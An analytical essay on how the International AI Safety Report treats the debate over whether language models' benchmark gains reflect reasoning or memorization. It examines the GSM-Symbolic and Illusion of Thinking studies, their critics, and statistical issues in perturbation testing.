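# How the International AI Safety Report presents the dispute over reasoning and memorization

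## The report and the terms of the dispute

The International AI Safety Report ("the Report") is a government-backed series of reviews of research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The Report is mainly for policymakers, who need to know what these systems can do and what could go wrong with them.

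Much of what we know about what AI models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Scores on benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming have risen steeply, but researchers disagree about what this means. Some think the models have become better at reasoning and can apply that skill to new problems. Others think much of the improvement comes from memorized answers, test questions that leaked into the training data, and shortcuts that produce correct answers without the skill being tested.

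### Who writes the Report, and who only comments on it

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to build a shared evidence base on the risks of the most advanced AI. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it, with support from a secretariat at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), according to the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In a press release, the UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration for the guiding principles. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and no government has that power over Bengio's text.

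Under the principles in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair had the final say on the report's scope, who joined the writing group, and the content, including its wording. Those principles covered only the interim report and the first full report. For the second full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a slightly more collective arrangement, in which a writing team of more than 30 people, led by Bengio, "jointly had full discretion" over the content.

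According to the abstract of Bengio (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to the Expert Advisory Panel. The panel gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The panel then read a consolidated draft, as did a group of senior academic advisers, civil society organizations and companies. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models' scores are part of the dispute. These companies can comment, and the writers adopt comments where they think it appropriate.

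Under one of the report's founding principles, the UK government required the writers to state where experts agree, acknowledge "where and why" they disagree, and present the debate objectively. Panel members who still objected to a near-final draft of the interim or first full report could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Ahead of the second full report, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice the government updated in July 2025, restated the duty to present disagreement. Writers can meet that duty by describing both sides of the dispute over reasoning fairly, without saying which is right.

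Five editions have appeared so far:

- 17 May 2024: the interim report, which appeared as the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.
- 29 January 2025: the first full report, which the team presented at the AI Action Summit in Paris that February.
- October 2025: the First Key Update, a short edition on capabilities and their implications for risk, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*.
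- November 2025: the Second Key Update, on risk management and technical safeguards, which a press release on AAP, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, announced.
- 3 February 2026: the second full report, with the date from another press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

(Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI with Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report came out in July 2026, as Phillips (2026) describes in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, and it belongs to a separate series.)

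The second full report draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover models and studies from 2026. This matters a good deal because a benchmark can go from very hard to nearly solved within a year.

### The asterisk in the reference lists

Some entries in the reference lists carry an asterisk to flag a commercial interest. In the First Key Update, it marks work published by an AI company and preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed) with at least half of their authors at for-profit AI companies. The 2026 rule differs slightly in that it covers papers in general, not only preprints, and sets the threshold at "more than half" of the authors.

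The asterisk is useful, but its absence is only weak evidence of independence. The 2026 list has no asterisk beside the conference paper on chain-of-thought prompting by Jason Wei and colleagues, though Google researchers wrote it. That would fit the older wording, since the paper is not a preprint, but it is hard to reconcile with the newer wording.

An asterisk also does not show which side a study favors. In the First Key Update, asterisks mark both the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its own reasoning model and two skeptical studies by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking* and *GSM-Symbolic*.

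### Four ways to get the same sum right

The 2026 glossary has an entry for data contamination but none for memorization, shortcuts or generalization, although the dispute turns on all four. An invented school problem is enough to pin them down:

> A baker packs rolls into boxes of 12. She fills 7 boxes and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls did she bake? Options: 24, 79, 84, 89.

The answer is 89. Suppose that four models all choose it, so that all four get the same mark.

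One of them reproduces the answer from its training text, which contained this exact question followed by its answer. This is memorization, which means producing an answer by recalling training text instead of working it out.

Another model recognizes a near-copy of the question. Its training text included an older version of the worksheet, with 9 rolls to a box, 6 boxes, 4 rolls left over and a written solution. The model puts the new numbers into the old solution. The underlying problem is data contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. The model that recalls the exact question has contaminated training data as well. Contamination differs from memorization, because a model could be trained on a leaked question and retain nothing of it. Near-copies are harder to detect than exact copies, because a search of the training data for the exact wording of the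 test would miss them.

A third model doesn't use the details about the baker. It picks the largest option because the right option on this worksheet is usually the largest. This is a shortcut, a cue or loophole that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure.

The remaining model works out the answer, multiplying because the boxes hold equal numbers of rolls and adding because the leftover rolls are extra. It generalizes if it can do the same for problems unlike those in its training data, so a single answer of 89 cannot show generalization. The 2026 glossary does have an entry for the opposite, "out-of-distribution failure", in which a system fails on inputs or tasks that it did not encounter in training.

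Follow-up questions can separate the four:

| Follow-up question | Right answer | Recalls the text | Matches a near-copy | Picks the largest option | Works it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes of 14 instead of 12 (options 26, 93, 98, 103) | 103 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| No leftovers, but the last of the 7 boxes is 5 rolls short (options 24, 79, 84, 89) | 79 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
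| The original question, with 420 among the options in place of 24 | 89 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

Changing the numbers exposes only the model that recalls the text. Changing the structure exposes every model except the one that works out the answer, but it doesn't show which of the three faults a model has. Only the three follow-ups together produce a different pattern of results for each model.

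Researchers run tests like these on real models. In a perturbation test, they change a known question in ways that should not affect the ability to solve it, then measure how far the score falls. Real results are less clear than those in the table. A real model can recall some questions, match others and work out the rest, so researchers see a partial fall across hundreds of questions. The score can also fall because the changed question is harder. For example, 14 × 7 is a slightly harder product than 12 × 7, and the version with the short box is arguably a different problem, since it needs a subtraction.

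It is hardest to distinguish matching a near-copy from working the problem out. A model that can adapt the baker's solution only to other bakers has learned very little. If it can also adapt it to gardeners with rows of bulbs, and then to any story about equal groups and a remainder, it has learned more or less what the school wanted to teach. Generalization is a matter of degree, from handling new numbers to handling new wording, new structure and new subjects, so two people who disagree about whether a model generalizes may have different degrees in mind.

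### How a reasoning model learns to write its steps

Many of the recent gains in the disputed scores come from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer (the 2026 report uses the term "reasoning systems"). Like other language models, they start with pre-training, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a network and adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, until it captures patterns in the data. Leaked test questions can enter the training data at this stage, along with other text from the internet.

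The next stage is reinforcement learning, which Bengio and colleagues describe as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalizing it for undesirable ones. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Over many rounds, the model comes to write longer workings, break problems into parts and compare candidate answers.

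Those workings are the model's chain of thought. The 2026 report illustrates the difference they make with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning training immediately answers that it is a sugar cube, then defends the answer line by line. A reasoning model works through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. This uses more inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering rather than during training.

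A chain of thought is evidence that the model worked the answer out, and often the best evidence an outsider has, but it is not proof, because the chain is text that the model produced and may differ from the computation that produced the answer. If the check covers only the final answer, a faulty chain that ends in 89 gets the same reward as a sound one. A model that remembers the worksheet's printed solution will also write "7 × 12 = 84, 84 + 5 = 89", the same text as a model that works it out. And some models learn their chains by imitation, through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

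### Whether it works, and whether it is reasoning

Arguments about reasoning and memorization tend to conflate two questions. One is whether a score predicts success on problems that are new to the model, and the other is whether the process that produced the score should be called "reasoning".

People can test a prediction about a model's performance by writing new problems, running the model on them and counting the correct answers. They can argue about how new the problems have to be, but once they agree on that, the test produces a score.

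Whether to call this process reasoning is harder to settle by experiment. Researchers can look inside a model and try to find out, for example, whether it represents the intermediate result 84 before it writes 89, but the answer also depends on what one means by reasoning. The First Key Update explains in a footnote that it uses "reasoning" and "think" for observable changes in how models process information, without implying consciousness or human-like cognition. It adds that whether the models reason in a deeper sense "remains an active area of scientific and philosophical debate".

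Performance on new problems cannot settle whether a system reasons without a premise about what reasoning requires. A pocket calculator correctly answers sums that nobody has typed into it before, but hardly anyone would say that it reasons. A student who understands long division will still make mistakes on a twelve-digit example, and her teacher does not conclude that she had memorized the short ones. A natural premise is that anyone who reasons knows a general procedure and so should be able to apply it to larger cases. If so, a collapse on larger cases is strong evidence that a model does not reason. Without that premise, the collapse shows that the model is unreliable on large cases but does not settle whether to call what it does reasoning.

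Prediction seems the more pressing of the two for a government that has to decide how far to trust a test score. A model that can find security holes in unfamiliar software poses the same risk whatever anyone calls the process. But predicting success on new test problems falls short of predicting success at work. The Report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how systems perform in tests and how they perform in real use. A model could pass every version of the baker problem and still get a real bakery's accounts wrong, where some of the numbers are missing and nobody has said which sum to do.

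## Test questions with changed numbers or added clauses

In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues write that reasoning models' performance can be sensitive to the choice of test, "dropping by as much as 65% when benchmark questions are rephrased". If that figure were right, it would nearly settle the dispute in the skeptics' favor, because wording should make little difference to a model that works out its answers.

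The figure comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple. The study did find a 65% drop, but in a model that was not a reasoning model, and after the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the questions rather than rephrasing them.

*GSM-Symbolic* is a perturbation test, so a drop in score counts against a model only if the new questions are no harder than the originals, each question has only one defensible answer, and the drop is too large to be due to chance. Critics have challenged the study on all three points.

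### From one question to fifty

The researchers started with GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic operations. They turned 100 questions from its test set into templates. In one original question, Sophie's nephew has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. Sophie buys him a tube of bouncy balls, which brings his total to 62 toys, so the tube held 14 balls. In the template, Sophie can have any name, the nephew can be a cousin or a brother, and each number is a variable with a permitted range.

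A program then generated 50 versions of each template, making 5,000 questions in 50 sets of 100. The researchers read ten versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

They tested 25 models. Of these, 21 were fairly small open models from Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Meta, and four were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. Only o1-mini and o1-preview were reasoning models. Every prompt began with eight solved examples. These are the scores of five of the models, in percent:

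| Model | Full GSM8K test | The 100 originals | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 85.3 | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

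Changing only the names hardly lowered scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues chart this change for six models, and five scored slightly higher than on the original questions. Changing the numbers had a larger effect on some models. Google's Gemma2-9b-it went from 87% on the originals to 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both. Scores for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama3-8b-instruct hardly changed. The researchers write that all models did worse on the new versions, but their table shows o1-mini rising from 93% to 94.5%.

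GSM-Symbolic also tested models on longer questions. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. One added clause cuts the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and another takes 25% off any bill over $10. Together they lower the price of the hour to $18. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra clause and to 41.8% with two. o1-preview scored 92.7% with no extra clauses, 95.4% with one and 94.0% with two, so it showed no overall decline. The other reasoning model, o1-mini, lost about five points, much like GPT-4o.

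Mirzadeh and colleagues note that as clauses are added, the number of steps grows steadily while scores fall faster and faster, and they take this as a sign of pattern matching. A fixed chance of error at each step doesn't explain the faster decline, since Gemma2-9b-it kept 86% of its score after the first added clause and only 61% of the remaining score after the second. But the two clauses may not be equally hard. For example, a discount that applies only above a threshold is a new kind of step, and the researchers say that a clause need not add exactly one step.

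### Five small kiwis

The 65% comes from the part of the study called GSM-NoOp (for "no operation"), in which the researchers added a remark that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8b both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

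Every model scored much lower here. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model without reasoning training, fell the most, dropping 65.7 percentage points from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%. o1-mini fell 29.1 points, and o1-preview fell 17.5, the smallest drop on the chart.

The sentence in the First Key Update is therefore wrong about which models' scores dropped and why. The study's closest equivalent to rephrasing was changing names, which had almost no effect on scores. The wording of the paper's abstract may have contributed to the error, because it reports drops of "up to 65%" across "all state-of-the-art models", which is easy to read as describing the best models of the time. The second full report refers instead to irrelevant information, which describes this kind of test much better.

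A corrected sentence would still count against reasoning models, because o1-mini got a third of school arithmetic questions wrong when they included an irrelevant remark, such as one about small kiwis.

### Whether the clause was irrelevant

Subtracting the small kiwis could also be fairly sensible. People who write problems usually include details for a reason, so a solver might guess that the five small kiwis aren't meant to count. If models subtract them for this reason, the fall in score reflects a different interpretation of the question.

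This excuse does not cover every error in the study. In one problem, the model must work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies listed at current prices, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90. It is hard to read the question in a way that makes this answer correct.

Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a follow-up in which all eight solved examples in the prompt were versions of the question the model was about to face, without the irrelevant remark. Phi-3-medium barely improved, going from 29.4% to 30.2%, but some much weaker models improved greatly. Gemma2b rose from 4.7% to 48.3%, and Mistral-7b from 16.2% to 62.5%. The researchers see a deeper flaw in the models that did not improve. But copying the pattern of the examples would have produced the right answer, and the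 weaker models seem to have done that. Phi-3-medium evidently responded to the added remark itself, which would be unexpected if it were only matching patterns.

In the other follow-up, the eight examples came from different questions, each with an irrelevant remark that the solution ignored. A solver who was only guessing at the questioner's intentions should have learned by the eighth example to ignore such remarks. Phi-3-medium did worse than before, at 22.6%, and Llama3-8b-instruct stayed at about 19%. This result is the study's best evidence against the charitable reading.

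A more direct check appeared in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Apple never released its irrelevant-clause questions, so the post uses new ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting remark for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then sorted the remarks into truly irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant, and put only 117 in the first group. That group included "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls", but not a remark that some items had been on sale for €12 last month.

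On the unsorted questions, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by almost exactly as much as Apple had reported, according to the post. On the 117 questions that passed, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o result matters most because Apple tested the same model and found a 32-point drop. Progress between 2024 and 2026 can't explain why that model now loses almost nothing, so the difference must come from the questions.

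How much this result counts in the models' favor depends on the filter, which was very strict. It removed a remark about last month's sale price, which a teacher would expect a pupil to ignore. Apple's test was about tempting remarks of this sort, and those that survived the filter may be the ones that tempt nobody. Asking one language model which remarks could reasonably mislead another is also somewhat circular. A second check by Claude Opus kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, and the two models often disagreed about borderline cases, but the drops were indistinguishable from zero under either filter. With only 117 questions, the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

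I would want people to do the sorting before treating the matter as closed.

### How much of a small drop is luck

The drops from new names and numbers were much smaller, and the main objection to them is statistical. Suppose a model gets 95 out of 100 questions right. If each question is an independent trial, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 0.022. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 4 points either way. A model whose true success rate is 91% could therefore score 95% by chance. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,800 questions.

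By this calculation, o1-preview's fall from 96% to 92.7% could easily be due to chance. In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) applied a standard significance test to each of the 25 models and found no significant difference for 21. One of the other four, Llama3-8b, did significantly better on the new questions.

Even a count of four models may be too high. In Apple's table, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have the same scores and standard deviations on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions, although their scores on the 100 original questions differ by 17 and 13 points. This looks like a copying mistake. If so, only Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 remain, and both are old, weak models.

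Ivanova and colleagues make a similar point about the variation between the 50 sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues find it striking that Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets lie more than 12 points apart, even though the sets differ only in names and numbers. But if a model had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would give its scores on sets of 100 questions a standard deviation of about 4 points, more than the observed 3. This leaves open why a model that solves a problem with one set of numbers fails it with another. Ivanova and colleagues answer that people do this too, for instance when they forget to carry a digit.

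Mirzadeh and colleagues had run their own significance test and got a very different result, with nearly all of the drops significant. Their test compares the average of the 50 new sets with the score on the 100 original questions, but it treats that original score as exact and so ignores the luck in it. By the same test, o1-mini's *rise* from 93% to 94.5% is also highly significant.

In a later revision of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues respond to this criticism by keeping their test, describing the alternative, and conceding that under their critics' assumptions the results would not be significant. They add that they don't think extensive statistical testing contributes much to the paper's main point. That is a reasonable defense of the irrelevant-clause results, since no margin of error accounts for a loss of 65.7 points, or even 17.5. But the claim that models do worse when only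 names and numbers change rests on differences of a few points, so the defense is weak there.

The critics' test also has a weakness, because it ignores the link between each original and its 50 variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a statistical model that gives every template its own baseline difficulty. They reran 20 of the open models and found a significant change for eight. Chance alone would produce about one false alarm in 20 tests at the 5% level. Eight is too many to dismiss, even though some of the models are closely related, so some of the small models do perform worse on the new versions.

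### Bigger numbers

Models may do worse on the changed questions because larger numbers give them more chances to make a mistake. Sophie's template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of bouncy balls from between 85 and 200. The original question had 62 and 14, so the template cannot produce it.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much this matters for the Sophie question. They measured how often two models add correctly at various sizes, then calculated the chance of getting all three sums right. For Phi-3.5-mini, that chance was 82.1% with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones, a gap of 4.5 points, compared with the model's actual drop of 5.9 points across all the templates. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points, and the model had no actual drop. The estimates match the results well, but they come from a single template.

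Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered whether changing the numbers might make the arithmetic harder. They say they kept the number ranges close to the originals, widening them slightly to get enough valid versions, and they found that Gemma2-9b and Phi-3-medium add almost perfectly up to four digits. But Długosz and colleagues compared the two full sets of questions and found that the numbers in the new versions are systematically larger. When they controlled for this, half of the remaining significant drops were no longer significant.

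The prompt also seems to have contributed to the drop. Długosz and colleagues tested the eight affected models with four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of written sums. For five of the models, the drop was no longer significant under any of the four formats. It disappeared even when the researchers only reworded the solved examples, which suggests that arithmetic errors were not the only cause. For these five models, a lower score on the standard prompt is therefore poor evidence about reasoning in general.

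### Asking the same question many times

The First Key Update cites two more studies of robustness, each for a general point about the limits of benchmarks. One is *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Yu and colleagues, which is similar to Apple's study. It reports that models score lower when researchers change the numbers in a problem, and that they guess when information needed for the solution is missing.

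The other, *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, repeats each question without changing it. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The study's metric, G-Pass@k, is the probability that at least a chosen share of *k* attempts at a question are correct.

If a model solves a problem 80% of the time and tries it five times, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A developer could truthfully report 80% or nearly 100% for this model, but the 33% is more useful to someone who needs it to be right every time. An inconsistent model isn't necessarily one that memorizes, since people are inconsistent too, but a score from a single run doesn't show the inconsistency at all.

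### Whether newer models still lose points

The drops on school arithmetic have mostly shrunk. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same 100 problems as Apple's study and finds that only GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapses when distracting context surrounds the question. Apple had also tested that model, and its accuracy fell 40 points when an irrelevant clause was added. Stronger models also handle most changes in format and wording, which had caused errors in earlier models.

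Part of this was bound to happen, because a model that gets nearly everything right on both versions can't show much of a drop. GPT-4o was already that accurate in 2024 on questions with new names and numbers. Apple also published its templates and most of the generated questions, so later models may have trained on them. *GSM-SEM*, a framework for rewriting benchmark questions, is meant to avoid this by producing new variants on every run. It changes the people, objects and relationships in a problem but keeps the calculation.

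Arithmetic errors probably matter less than they used to. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compares ways of answering Apple's questions with new names and numbers. The least robust method was having the model write a program and a computer do the arithmetic. The likely reason is that current models can already do arithmetic of this size, but they may still translate the problem into the wrong program, which gives a wrong answer even if the computer runs it correctly.

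Frontier models still lose accuracy on some altered versions of harder problems. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) alters olympiad-style competition problems by renaming variables, moving the mathematics to another setting, inserting distractions or adding typing errors. Experts make some of the changes, exploiting mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. The published drops in accuracy are examples, so they show that such failures exist but give little idea of how common they are.

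*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) may be the cleanest of the recent tests. It gives models a list of logical conditions and asks whether all of them can hold at once. The researchers then shuffle the list, which doesn't change the right answer, make any number larger or add a confusing remark. Yet the order of the conditions significantly affected the scores of the four main models on every type of problem in the study. For one type, shuffling improved the scores. The researchers' explanation is that related conditions placed side by side can form a misleading local pattern, which leads a model to commit too early to a wrong structure.

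## Puzzles of rising difficulty and the steps models write

Another way to test for reasoning is to make a problem larger while keeping its rules the same. The First Key Update relies on a study of this kind. Bengio and colleagues write that reasoning models "cannot solve problems above certain complexity levels", even with adequate computing power. They take this as a sign that the models' success may rest on sophisticated pattern-matching rather than "true" reasoning.

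*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy eventually fell to about zero on all of them. Four of the paper's six authors had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. Newspapers covered the result, and critics published rebuttals within days. The main finding held up, although some others did not. Pattern-matching is only one of the explanations that fit the main finding.

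### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues began with competition mathematics and found the results hard to interpret. Reasoning models had a bigger lead over standard models on the 2025 paper of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 paper. Either reasoning helps more on harder problems, or less of the newer paper had leaked into the training data. Human contestants did better on the 2025 paper, which suggests that it wasn't harder. The researchers therefore turned to puzzles whose size they could set and whose every move a program could check:

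- **Tower of Hanoi:** N disks sit in order of size on one of three pegs. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** N red and N blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them. They swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other color, and never move backward. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
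- **River Crossing:** N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for up to three pairs, and three people for more.
- **Blocks World:** N blocks stand in two stacks, and the solver interleaves them into one, moving only the top block of a stack. The number of moves grows roughly in line with N.

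Most of the comparisons pair a reasoning model with its standard version, either Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode or DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Researchers could read these models' chains of thought. The accuracy tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments models read and write), and the researchers analyzed 25 attempts for each puzzle and size. An answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

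### Where accuracy fell to zero

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote much less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. The pattern held when the standard models could spread as many tokens as the reasoning models used over several attempts and needed only one to be right.

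In Tower of Hanoi, the collapse came at around eight disks. R1, for example, solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and none with nine. The reasoning models generally got further into a solution than the standard models before their first mistake, but beyond the point of collapse the standard models sometimes got further.

The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, then shorter ones near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although most were far below their token limits. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

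Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution procedure in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They find this surprising, since following a procedure should take much less work than devising one.

For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers gave the models a full recipe, which is to move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. The Checker Jumping procedure is only a search. The model has to try each possible move in turn and back up from dead ends, so even if it follows the procedure faithfully, it still has to find the solution. One critic suggested that the Hanoi recipe didn't help because the models already knew it. The researchers replied that the less familiar Checker Jumping procedure didn't help either, but this reply is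 weakened by how much searching that procedure left to the models.

### Whether the models ran out of room

The best-known rebuttal is by Alex Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to RCR Wireless' *Thinking about 'the illusion of thinking'* (2025), he apparently first posted it as a joke. But it makes specific claims that others could check, and Apple's researchers dropped part of their results because of one of them.

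In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argues that the models failed at Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long to write down. His first estimate assumed that a model rewrote the whole list of moves after each move, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models' accuracy actually collapsed. Commenters pointed out that the models write the list only once. At about 10 tokens per move, they have room for 12 disks, and an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens.

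Lawsen then suggested that the models stop early to keep their answers short. He quotes a model's output from someone else's replication: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may explain some of the fall in effort on the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain why the models Apple tested made wrong moves. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten.

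Two replications also count against the explanation. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on puzzles with up to eight disks. Success fell to near zero even though no answer hit the token limit, but they ran each test only once. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, so no single reply had to be long. In ten trials at each size, it still failed consistently once the puzzle had about eight disks or more.

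Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the results for more than 12 disks, where the limit could matter. The collapse at eight stands.

### River crossings that nobody could solve

Lawsen was right about River Crossing. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the study included such cases and counted each one as a failure. The revised paper leaves them out, although its explanation, that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, understates the problem. Lawsen goes too far when he writes that models scored zero for correctly recognizing that these puzzles were impossible, since he gives no example of a model that recognized this.

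The researchers reply that the models had mostly failed already by three pairs, on a puzzle with an 11-move solution. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable puzzles, and it had little trouble with any that used a two-person boat, including the three-pair one. The failure at three pairs therefore seems specific to the models Apple tested. Gemini did struggle with four and five pairs in a three-person boat, which can be solved in very few ways.

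Gemini also reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The solution is simple, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same pattern for 197 crossings. Still, Gemini wrote nearly 200 correct moves in a row, so length alone doesn't make a model fail.

Lawsen also found a flaw in Blocks World. The prompt he quotes from the original study required the *shortest* solution, but the scoring program accepted any valid one. He points out that the shortest solution is much harder to find, so a model that followed the instructions literally would have been solving a harder puzzle than it needed to. The prompt in the revised paper no longer includes that requirement.

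### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, but admits that he ran too few trials for solid statistics. He concludes that the models' reasoning is intact when they don't have to write out every move.

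The test can't show that, because this program is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could recall it from its training text. Shojaee and colleagues object to tools in general on similar grounds. They compare a model that uses a tool to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. The teacher already has the answers and wants to know whether the student understands.

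The two sides' results fit together fairly well, though. The models Lawsen tested could write down the procedure, and the models Apple tested did no better when given it. At least in Tower of Hanoi, the models apparently knew the procedure but couldn't carry it out for long enough.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple have toned down their conclusion somewhat. The abstract on Apple's website refers to "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", but the researchers cut "crucial" and "true" from the revised version. The revised paper mentions pattern-matching, the explanation favored in the First Key Update, only as a question in the introduction.

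### How small mistakes produce a collapse

A model could know the procedure perfectly and still collapse, simply because it makes an occasional mistake. Suppose that it gets each move right with probability *p* and that one wrong move ruins the answer. Its chance of a perfect solution is then *p* raised to the power 2ᴺ − 1:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
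| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right would usually solve the puzzle with five disks and almost never with eight. It is equally accurate at each move in both cases, but eight disks require more moves. On a chart, the resulting drop looks like the limit of an ability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that an error rate of one in 1,000 would be excellent on an ordinary benchmark but makes failure inevitable in a task with many thousands of steps.

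In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps a model can complete. For a success rate *s* and an accuracy per step *p*, that number is about ln(*s*) / ln(*p*). Two models with 99% and 99.9% accuracy per step would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the first has an even chance of completing 69 steps and the second has an even chance of completing 693.

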